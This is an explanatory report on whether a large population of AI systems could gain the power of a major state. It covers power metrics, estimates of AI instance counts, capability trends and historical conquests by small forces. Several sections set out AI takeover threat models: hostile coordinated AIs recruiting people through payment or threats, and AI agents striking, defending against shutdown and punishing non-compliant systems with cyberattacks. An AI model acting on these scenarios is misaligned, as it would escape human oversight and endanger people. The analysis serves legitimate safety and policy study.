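# Could advanced AI systems form a civilisation with the power of a major state?

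## What would count as an AI civilisation with the power of a major state?

An AI civilisation is a hypothetical society made up of a large population of AI systems, with its own economy, way of making collective decisions and means of defence. Researchers in AI safety and philosophy ask whether such a society could become as powerful as the United States or China, and some people who run AI companies now ask a similar question in public. No one has observed such a society. Observations of human states and present-day AI systems provide a starting point, but most of the rest is calculation from assumptions or conjecture.

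In this scenario, companies and governments come to run many millions of AI systems, which do most of the work in offices and laboratories and eventually in factories. A large share of these systems begin to act as a group. Together they earn and spend money, decide what to build, keep their own machines running and can seriously harm anyone who tries to shut them down. Governments then have to deal with the group much as they deal with a rival country, through trade, treaties, threats or war.

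An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and a company with enough chips can run a great many instances of the same model at once. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a bank account or a robot arm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to replace human labour across most of the economy. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from nearly the same definition and narrows it to systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can anticipate and plan around what others will do, and have abilities broadly comparable to those of humans.

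### States, great powers and civilisations

Under Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Few countries are parties to the treaty, but lawyers commonly treat this list as customary international law, according to *International Legal Persons*, a law textbook chapter. Under Article 3, a state exists politically whether or not other states recognise it.

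A society of AI systems might be able to run a government and conduct some form of diplomacy. Its claim to a permanent population is more doubtful, because an operator can start or stop an instance at will. Territory looks like the hardest requirement to meet, since the instances would run in data centres on land that belongs to human states. Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or physical territory.

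Legal statehood is a poor measure of power, though. Tuvalu and Nauru are states but could not fight a war. A society that controlled enough power stations, chip plants and weapons would be dangerous even if it did not legally count as a state.

Political scientists have a separate term, great power, for the few most important states, but they disagree about its meaning. *Who Are You Calling a Great Power?* (Stuster, 2023) surveys the definitions. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, looked for what lets a state sustain its defence: defensible territory, an economy that can fund the armed forces and the rest of government, enough people to staff both, and the political stability and competence to use these resources well. Jack Levy added that great powers treat the order of the whole international system as their concern, and that their peers treat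 them as rough equals. Nuno Monteiro's stricter definition requires a great power to be able to sustain military operations in a distant region, without help, on a scale close to that of the strongest state. He used it to argue that the United States was the only great power left.

John Mearsheimer has a simpler test, which the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) quotes in *Back to Bipolarity*. A great power must be able to "put up a serious fight" in an all-out conventional war against the most powerful state in the world, but it does not have to win. This test suits an AI civilisation better than the others because it depends on what an actor could do to the strongest state, not on land or diplomatic rank. With one addition from Levy and Monteiro, a great power is a state that can put up a serious fight against the strongest state and shape events far beyond its own borders.

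The test has two weaknesses here. First, it concerns conventional war, so an actor that was strong in cyberattacks or engineered diseases could be extremely dangerous and still fail it. Second, no one has run the test since the invention of nuclear weapons. Stuster points out that analysts therefore rely on estimates of military capability, some of which have been badly wrong. Analysts would have even less past evidence for estimating the capability of an army of software.

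Civilisation is the loosest of the three words. In 1950 the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe listed ten traits that set the first cities apart from villages, including full-time specialists, a surplus that rulers collected, writing and long-distance trade. AI systems would easily meet the criteria of writing and specialisation, but it is less clear what would count as a city for them. In the present debate the word has a more modest meaning. It refers to a society that can keep itself going, rather than a single clever machine or a fleet of programs that a company rents out.

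### Two ways to measure national power

The Composite Index of National Capability, usually shortened to CINC, is the most widely used score of a country's strength. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the data set behind it, covers the years 1816 to 2022 and has six components. Two describe the population (everyone in the country, and those who live in cities), two describe heavy industry (output of iron and steel, and energy use), and two describe the armed forces (how many people serve, and how much the state spends on them). For each year the researchers convert a state's figure on each component into a share of the total for all states, and then average the six shares:

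CINC = (sum of the state's six shares) ÷ 6

Three of the six components are counts of people, so an AI civilisation with no human members would score zero on each. Even if it controlled every power station, steel mill and weapons budget on Earth, its overall score could not exceed 0.5.

Counting instances as people would remove that ceiling but create a worse problem, because the score would then depend on how someone decided to count them. The index is already sensitive to errors in counting. When Correlates of War corrected a single typing error that had inflated Russia's military personnel for 2000, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Deciding whether each running copy of a drone-control program counts as a soldier could change a score by far more.

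CINC also has no component for technology, organisation or skill. As a result, Lind notes, the index ranks the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviet economy was falling behind the technological frontier, and ranks India third in the world in 2007. The omission would matter most for an actor whose main assets were software, chips and research. Of the index's components, only energy consumption would reflect a large build-out of data centres reasonably well. More fundamentally, the data set covers only states, so it would not include an AI civilisation at all.

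Michael Beckley, another political scientist, recommends multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head. His reasoning is that a huge, poor population can produce a great deal and consume nearly all of it, which leaves the government little to spend on power abroad. With Y for total output and N for population, the score is:

Y × (Y ÷ N) = Y² ÷ N

Lind checked this measure and several others against history. She took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 that scholars broadly accept, and expressed each country's strength as a percentage of the leading state's at the time. GDP and Beckley's composite separated great powers from other countries quite well. GDP per head on its own did not, because many rich countries are small, and both Japan before the Second World War and the Soviet Union were fairly poor. The table gives Lind's results, where "normal range" means the middle half of all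 cases.

| Measure, as % of the leading state | Normal range for great powers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 |
| Military expenditure | 23–105 | 48 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 |

These thresholds are lower than most people would guess. The Soviet Union tied up American diplomacy and military planning for decades with an economy that peaked at about 44 per cent of the American one. By this standard, an AI civilisation with about a quarter of American output might qualify, provided that a good part of that output went into arms. A rich AI economy with no weapons would not qualify. In 1980 Japan's composite score was 32 per cent of the American figure, above the normal range, but scholars did not count it as a great power, and its military spending was only 6 per cent of America's.

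Beckley's formula is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what to count as N, the population. If an AI economy has a quarter of US output and 50 million instances do the work, its composite score is 0.25² × 340 ÷ 50, or a little over 42 per cent of the American score, taking the US population as 340 million. That is far above the usual great-power range. If a billion smaller instances do the same work with the same factories and weapons, the score drops to about 2 per cent, well below that range.

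The formula includes population only as a proxy for what people must consume before any output is left over. For software, the equivalent costs are electricity, cooling, repairs and replacement chips rather than food and pensions. A better measure would subtract those costs from output and ignore population size, but nobody can calculate it now because no such economy exists.

GDP is also hard to use as a measure of an AI civilisation, because statisticians assign output to the country where the work happens. Whatever AI systems produced in a Virginia data centre would count towards US GDP, so a growing AI economy could look for years like a boom in its host countries. Work that AI instances did for one another without payment might not be counted at all.

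Lind acknowledges that her analysis assumes economic strength, whatever its source, remains the foundation of power because states use it to buy weapons and to bribe or coerce others. That assumption seems reasonable for an AI civilisation too. But every case in her sample is a human state with land and citizens, so applying her percentages to software goes well beyond the evidence and gives only a rough idea of scale.

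### AI-held and human-held power

Neither measure can show who is in charge. Two countries might have the same number of data centres and drone factories and use the same amount of energy, even if ministers give the orders in one and AI systems give them in the other.

Human-held power is power that people, companies or governments exercise through AI systems they direct. A government that runs its cyber defences and arms plants with a million AI agents, and can redirect those agents or switch them off, has human-held power, possibly a frightening amount. AI-held power is power that AI systems use for their own ends and that no person or state can overrule. It would exist if the agents in those plants stopped taking orders, guarded their own electricity supply and made what they chose, and the government could not stop them even with its army.

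Much of the writing about AI and world politics concerns power held by people. *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), describes four possible futures according to who controls the development of AI: American companies, the US government, a group of Chinese organisations, or an international consortium of governments and industry. People hold the power in all four. The study then raises the prospect that AI could have its own motives and become a geopolitical actor itself, which is the prospect this report considers. A country with a very capable AI-run army under firm human command would therefore count as an ordinary great power rather than an AI civilisation.

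AI systems could hold power without being hostile. AI researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve, and they worry most about misaligned systems with real power. But people might also deliberately hand power to systems whose goals they shared, or thought they shared. A system can also be misaligned without holding any power, if its operators can easily switch it off.

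Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom mark the upper limit of the scenario. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a machine, a human dictatorship or a democratic world government. A great power falls well short of either because it still has rivals that can hurt it. Goldstein limits his analysis of war to this middle range because if AI systems became vastly stronger than people, conflict would do them almost no harm and involve no real strategy.

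### Where the idea came from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote an early book on the idea, *Mind Children* (1988), in which he forecast that machines would surpass their makers and carry on as humanity's descendants. Bostrom supplied much of the political vocabulary in a 2006 essay on the singleton and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a central concern is a single system pulling far ahead of everyone else. Other writers described large populations of machine minds, which made the comparison with a country possible. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a society of software copies of human brains with its own economy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2022 essay that AI systems no cleverer than people might still overpower humanity if there were enough of them.

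Goldstein asks what the "possible paths to an AI state" are and what institutions such a state would have, and he complains that AI safety researchers and political scientists have completely neglected the matter. The idea reached a much larger audience in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. In its central passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants far more capable than any Nobel laureate. Amodei thought a competent security official might describe it as the gravest national security threat in a century. The number and the date are suppositions, and Amodei's company sells the technology. Other parts of the essay discuss power held by people, in autocratic governments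 and in AI companies, so a "country of geniuses" does not necessarily govern itself.

### Five requirements

An AI civilisation would have to meet five conditions at the same time to have the power of a major state.

1. Numbers and ability. There must be enough instances, and they must be good enough at research, industry, administration and war, to do the work that a large country's population does.
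2. Political unity. Fifty million agents that each carry out a different customer's instructions are a workforce. To count as a power they would need some way of settling on common decisions and making them stick.
3. Material independence. AI systems run on electricity and on chips that wear out, and at present people mine, build, ship and repair nearly everything involved. A society that others can starve of spare parts has limited freedom to defy them.
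4. Control of its own power. No owner, company or government can be in a position to overrule it. If one is, the power is human-held, however impressive the machines.
5. Survival of other states' reactions. Governments would probably notice a rival of this size while it was still growing, and they could restrict it, bargain with it or attack it. It would have to come through that period with its strength intact.

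## How good is the comparison between AI systems and a country?

People who compare AI systems with a country are usually thinking of the first of the five requirements, numbers and ability. The comparison comes from thought experiments by Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Robin Hanson. All three imagine millions of machine workers, though they start from different technologies. Only Karnofsky shows how he estimated the number.

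### Geniuses, copies and emulated brains

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay about a "country of geniuses", defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can later run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a model might be one to two years away, or much further.

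Amodei imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, with each genius representing an instance of an AI model. They take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He infers that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies, but he answers that they could take control of existing robots, build new ones or pay people to act for them.

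Amodei does not derive the figure of 50 million. His definition supports only "millions", which he ties to the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. He also concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from complete obedience to something quite alien. This matters here because 50 million obedient geniuses would be mercenaries, as Amodei remarks, and humans would hold their power. A short review headed *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* objects to the premises, counting superhuman ability, long autonomous work and coordination among copies as significant remaining obstacles.

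Karnofsky made his calculation in 2022 on his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The amount of computation used to train the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run further copies.

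The result depends entirely on the ratio between the computation needed to train an AI system and the computation needed to run a copy of it. Karnofsky had to guess both figures, which he adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing needs of future AI. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of her central estimate, so using hers and changing nothing else cuts the population to about 30 million. Karnofsky points out that her central assumptions taken together would give a larger population than his, because they also increase the computation needed for training. Electricity may limit the population, however. The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect power shortages to stop training runs from growing much beyond 2 × 10²⁹ operations. With Karnofsky's figure for running a copy, a training run of that size corresponds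 to about 60 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky concludes from these numbers that a population of this size, with human-like skills and the aim of overthrowing humanity, could succeed. He compares it to a vast number of skilled people on another planet who attack Earth using only the internet. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems are hostile and coordinated, so the essay covers what such a population could do and leaves open whether one would ever form.

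*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems". Hanson assumes that engineers can scan a particular human brain, run a working model of it on a computer, copy the model and change its speed, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. He also assumes competitive, lightly regulated markets. Employers would then copy the best workers for as long as it was profitable. Wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, and most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. A typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed in a dense, hot city, while humans lived comfortably on the margins.

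Ems resemble a country's inhabitants more closely than any other machines would, because they have human minds. They form friendships, play politics and fear the destruction of war. Language models are not copies of anyone, so most of Hanson's social predictions do not apply to them. He also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which looks doubtful now that language models have come so far and no one has emulated a human brain. His economics of copying does apply, because a company trains one worker and then pays only for the hardware to run its copies. A review on Econlib (2016) accepted the premise of ems but complained that Hanson did not reason from it rigorously.

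### Counting the instances

A rough formula gives the number of instances that a set of chips can run:

instances = utilisation × total computing speed ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second)

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, a little shorter than an average word. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful work. Suppose that utilisation is 0.3, the chips can do 10²¹ operations per second in total, each token takes 10¹² operations, and an instance needs 10 tokens per second to keep up with a person:

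0.3 × 10²¹ ÷ (10¹² × 10) = 30 million

These inputs are only illustrative. The research institute Epoch AI published better ones in October 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips available for running models. After losses, these could do about 10²⁵ operations per day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second. Each token from GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably took 100 to 600 billion operations. Epoch AI combined these figures with an estimate from usage statistics and settled on about 19 trillion tokens per day.

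Epoch AI used two methods to convert OpenAI's tokens into digital workers. The first used the rate at which people think, about 380 words per minute or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and gave 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a software task that took a person an hour, between 100,000 and a million, and gave between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative, and it applies only to tasks that the models could already do.

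Digital workers are also not quite the same as instances, because Epoch AI counted in eight-hour days but servers run all day and night. Dividing by three gives the number of human-speed minds at work at any moment. This is about 26 million at the speed of human thought, close to the illustrative figure, and between 0.8 and 8 million at GPT-5's actual rate of token use.

Memory limits can cut the number sharply. For every token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. When that text is long, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic and the processors sit idle. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of only 5 to 30 per cent, and noted that long texts could lower it. Long reasoning also reduces the number, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before it acts needs far more than 10 tokens per second to keep pace with a person. The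 table keeps total speed at 10²¹ operations per second and computation at 10¹² operations per token, and changes the other two inputs.

| Case | Utilisation | Tokens per second | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative inputs | 0.3 | 10 | 30 million |
| Chips that wait on memory | 0.05 | 10 | 5 million |
| Long reasoning | 0.3 | 100 | 3 million |
| Both | 0.05 | 100 | 500,000 |

The same hardware could therefore run the equivalent of a large country's workforce or a single city's. Long reasoning matters most early in the scenario, because if the first systems to match top experts do so by reasoning at great length, there will initially be few of them.

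The earlier estimate covered only the chips OpenAI had for running models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, from May 2026, put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents, roughly 42 times as much. Scaling up in proportion gives about 290 million digital workers. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed used a different method and estimated that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks the models can do. At that rate, 20 million chips could replace 40 million experts at any moment, or 120 million working eight-hour days. The two results are of the same order of magnitude, and both are below Milkweed's figure of a billion human knowledge workers.

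Forecasts for the near future are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies of its AI at 50 times human speed with only 6 per cent of its computing power. That equals 50 million minds at human speed, the same number as in Amodei's essay, but it assumes large gains in efficiency. In one respect, such a figure understates the size of the AI workforce relative to a country's, because every instance works, while about half the people in a typical country are children, pensioners or otherwise outside the workforce.

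### How fast the population could grow

Human populations grow by a per cent or two a year at most. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated how fast AI research effort might grow, measured by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling by a factor of about 10 per year, so the same chips could run ten times as many instances. The stock of chips for running models was growing by a factor of about 2.5. Together:

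10 × 2.5 = 25 times per year

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent per year. A 25-fold increase in one year is growth of 2,400 per cent, which is about 600 times faster.

The paper projects that this pace will slow to an average of about 12 times per year over the coming decade if AI does not speed up its own improvement. In its most conservative case, growth slows to 5 times per year after AI matches human researchers. If AI systems began with the output of 100,000 expert researchers, they would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months at the current pace, and in just under three years at 5 times per year.

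Discoveries increase more slowly than the number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out, and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In their model, achieving a century of technological progress in ten years would require a 600-fold increase in total research effort over the decade. Fivefold growth each year would exceed that many times over.

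Physical experiments are the harder problem. A five-year drug trial takes five years however many statisticians design it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow ones elsewhere. They also argue that with abundant thinking available, researchers would learn more from each experiment. Averaging across fields may be a fair way to measure a century of progress, but it is less reassuring as a measure of national power, because an army needs better engines, explosives and factories, and mathematical proofs cannot replace them. The calculation also assumes that AI can already do nearly all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it fairly likely that AI will reach that point within two decades, but this is a judgement rather than a result of the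 calculation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

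Doubling a leading laboratory's pace is a large effect, and it surprised people. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the effect is small compared with the number of digital workers. Epoch AI put the combined staff of all the frontier laboratories at about 10,000, so if every one of several million digital workers counted as a researcher, the workforce would have grown several hundredfold. The pace has grown far less partly because customers use many of those instances and experiments also need chips. More importantly, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. Employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence and added that one person's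 gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### How long and how reliably AI systems can work

Ministries and armies need work that goes on for months and rarely fails. The usual measure of progress towards this is METR's time horizon, which is based on more than a hundred tasks. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to complete most of these tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

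Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR's confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 2026 figures therefore show that the best models can often complete tasks that take a person a working day, but not how much longer a task they could complete.

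Time horizons are much shorter at an 80 per cent success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at the two levels as very similar, so newer models should do better on both. But Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued in May 2026 that 50 per cent is a low bar and that there is no data at 95 or 99 per cent. He has a point, because errors accumulate. If nobody catches the mistakes, a 20-step job with an 80 per cent chance of success at each step succeeds about once in 90 attempts.

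METR acknowledges other limits. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for capable newcomers, who are slower than people who already know the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It says that, for these reasons, an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

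In METR's data, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for the population argument because running a million instances would not help with the tasks that the agent always fails. It would help with the mixed third, but only if someone could tell which answers were right.

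Spending more on a single problem also brings less progress than one might hope. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. With a budget of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The best agent gave better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. The test covered a single, heavily optimised task, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

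Evidence from everyday use is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (autumn 2026), Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted. His article contains little data from Anthropic, which had released less and is the company where METR found the doubling of pace. The two findings are compatible because METR's estimate of the doubling comes from an index of easily checked tasks that may exaggerate the real improvement. Assistants can also speed up a laboratory's work considerably without being able to run the laboratory.

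### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Even a reliable AI system has no influence on the world until somebody uses it. This point is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), against treating AI as a new kind of being. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They argue that inventing methods such as language models, turning them into useful products and getting organisations to adopt those products each happen on a different timescale. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, courts and armies have to rewrite procedures, satisfy regulators and learn from accidents, so their use of AI trails decades behind what the technology can do. Benchmark scores measure progress in methods, so they are a poor guide to economic effects.

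They also object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The objection applies equally to treating it as a separate country. If they are right, the millions of instances in the population formula are more like electric motors than citizens, because each works where some human organisation has installed it, for that organisation's purposes.

Several writers have replied to the original essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by oliviahelens, covers much the same ground as Scott Alexander's earlier *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. oliviahelens finds significant flaws in the original essay and suspects that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but the reason for its popularity doesn't affect whether it is right.

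A better reply is that some adoption has been very fast. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT handled 451 million messages per day in mid-2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that most of those messages do not put a machine in charge of anything important. They would find it harder to answer the point that AI companies use their own systems. A laboratory can use its models to build better models without waiting for hospitals or ministries to adopt them, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already happening. If the resulting systems were much more capable, they might also be easier for other organisations to adopt, because they could do more of the integration work themselves.

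That reply weakens the argument about speed but has little effect on the argument about power. A laboratory can improve its models in private, but an AI civilisation would also need a role in banks, power stations and arms factories, and for now people decide whether it gets one. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that many of the social consequences of powerful AI may take a few years longer than the technology itself, though this is a much shorter delay than Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

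### Whether a million copies equal a million people

People in a country of 50 million all have different experiences, whereas an AI company might run 50 million instances of one model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each run a million copies of one to three leading models, basically ten minds decide almost everything. He was concerned about whose values those minds would have, but his observation also casts doubt on comparing the number of instances with a country's population.

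An idealised vote shows why variety matters. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will almost always be right. If 1,000 copies of a model have the same 60 per cent chance but all make the same errors, the majority will be right only as often as one copy, 60 per cent of the time. This example exaggerates the difference, because real people share many errors and real copies do not behave identically. But GPT-5 always failed some of METR's tasks, which shows that shared errors are common among copies.

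Variety among workers hardly matters for a great deal of work. A tax office, a call centre or a chip plant needs the same job done the same way each time, so identical workers are an advantage. Copying also reduces training costs, because employers in Hanson's society prepare one em for a job and then make as many copies as they need. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* notes that Hanson expected at most about 1,000 scanned people to supply all the variety the em economy required. But he also thought that good teams of ems would combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, and that employers would want a wide spread of ability among trainees so that they could copy the best.

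AI companies can also create some variety among instances. Amodei imagines groups of instances trained further for particular tasks. Instances that read different documents or have different instructions will reach different conclusions. A company can also use extra computing power for fewer, more capable systems, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to achieve more together than a larger number of ordinary ones. Nobody has measured how many different people a million varied instances are equivalent to. The number probably depends on the work and is likely to be lowest in research and strategy, where a fresh approach is most valuable. Copies may find it easier to act together, but that is separate from how much each one adds.

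### Small forces that defeated large states

Population may be the wrong basis for comparing AI systems with a country. In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo pointed to three conquests in which the smaller side won. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded at most a few thousand Portuguese, seized Goa, Malacca and other ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Kokotajlo concluded that a moderate lead in technology, together with more experience of war and diplomacy, can let a tiny force take over a region of millions. If so, AI systems would need neither a country's population nor godlike intelligence to do the same.

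The usual objection is that the Spaniards were not really a tiny force. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined Cortés and did most of the fighting. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and found allies on the losing side. Smallpox also helped the Spaniards. It reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population. Before Pizarro arrived, it had probably also killed the Inca ruler whose death set off the civil war. Afonso had no such help from disease, so his is the most useful of Kokotajlo's cases, but he took ports rather than an empire and also had local partners.

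The point about allies changes the lesson but does not refute it. A small group with unusual abilities can become the centre of a coalition, and its partners may believe they are using it. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, expects AI systems to recruit people in this way, through payment, threats or promises of better treatment later. The point about disease is a stronger objection, because the conquerors of the Americas did not plan the epidemics and could not have won so quickly without them. AI systems would have no equivalent luck, although they might try to make a biological weapon.

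Kokotajlo's cases are also all successes. They leave out failures such as the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The defenders' position would differ too. The Aztecs had no Spaniards fighting for them, whereas a government that faced hostile AI systems would probably have AI systems too, and much would depend on which side those took.

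## Could many AI systems act as one political body?

The 50 million AI instances in Amodei's essay would be a large labour force, but to act as one political body they would also need a government. They would have to pool money and machines, settle disputes, punish members who took the benefits without contributing, and make decisions that bound even those who had voted against them.

Punishment matters because cooperation among self-interested members tends to break down without it. Suppose 1,000 agents can each give 10 hours of computing time to a common project, such as a shared defence against hackers. Each contribution is worth 0.1 hours to every agent, or 100 hours to the group. If all of them contribute, each agent pays 10 hours and gets 100 back. But an agent that cares only about itself loses 9.9 hours by contributing, whatever the others do, so it keeps its time and hopes to benefit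 from theirs. If they all reason this way, the project never starts. With c for the cost of a contribution, b for its benefit to each member and n for the number of members:

the group gains if n × b > c

a self-interested member contributes only if b > c

States deal with the difference between individual and group interests by collecting taxes and penalising people who don't pay. Members who cared about the group's total as much as their own share would need no penalties, because each would contribute whenever doing so increased that total. Much of the disagreement about whether AI systems could act as one political body is about whether they would be like this or would need penalties, as people do.

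Goldstein addresses this question before discussing war because a war needs at least two sides. In his view, AI systems need only enough collective decision-making to gather the power to compete with human states. A single very capable system, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones might each manage this. One reader of his online summary thought that neither AIs nor humans were likely to form a unified party. Goldstein replied that his paper discusses the issue but does not resolve it.

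### Goldstein's path from strikes to taxes

Goldstein expects digital tools to make it easier for AI systems to organise politically. They could poll one another online, pool funds through digital banking or cryptocurrency, and punish non-compliant systems with cyberattacks. He then sketches a sequence of increasingly demanding steps, without saying how likely any of them is.

The sequence starts with strikes at companies that employ AI workers. A strike is simple to organise because the strikers only have to stop work, but AI workers have less bargaining power than people because they are easier to replace. A factory owner has to find and train new workers, while a company can shut down agents that refuse to work and start new instances with different instructions, or switch to another developer's model. A strike would hurt the company much more if the refusal came from the model itself,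 so that new instances also refused, and the company had no good substitute.

AI systems might next pay for public goods, which benefit all of them whether or not they contributed. Goldstein's example is research on AI capabilities. This is an odd choice, because the research could produce new models with different goals that replace the models that paid for it. Better security or a reserve of computing power would be a safer investment.

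Formal rules for turning many preferences into one decision, such as majority voting, come next. These are harder to design for AI systems than for people because AI systems can copy themselves. Suppose that 60 instances in a group of 100 favour one policy and 40 favour another. If each of the 40 starts one more copy of itself, that side has 80 votes out of 140 and wins with 57 per cent. One vote per instance would therefore favour whoever could run the most instances, which at present means whoever controls the most chips. The group could instead give each model one vote, or weight votes by contributions, but it would have to choose a voting rule without already having an agreed way to make decisions.

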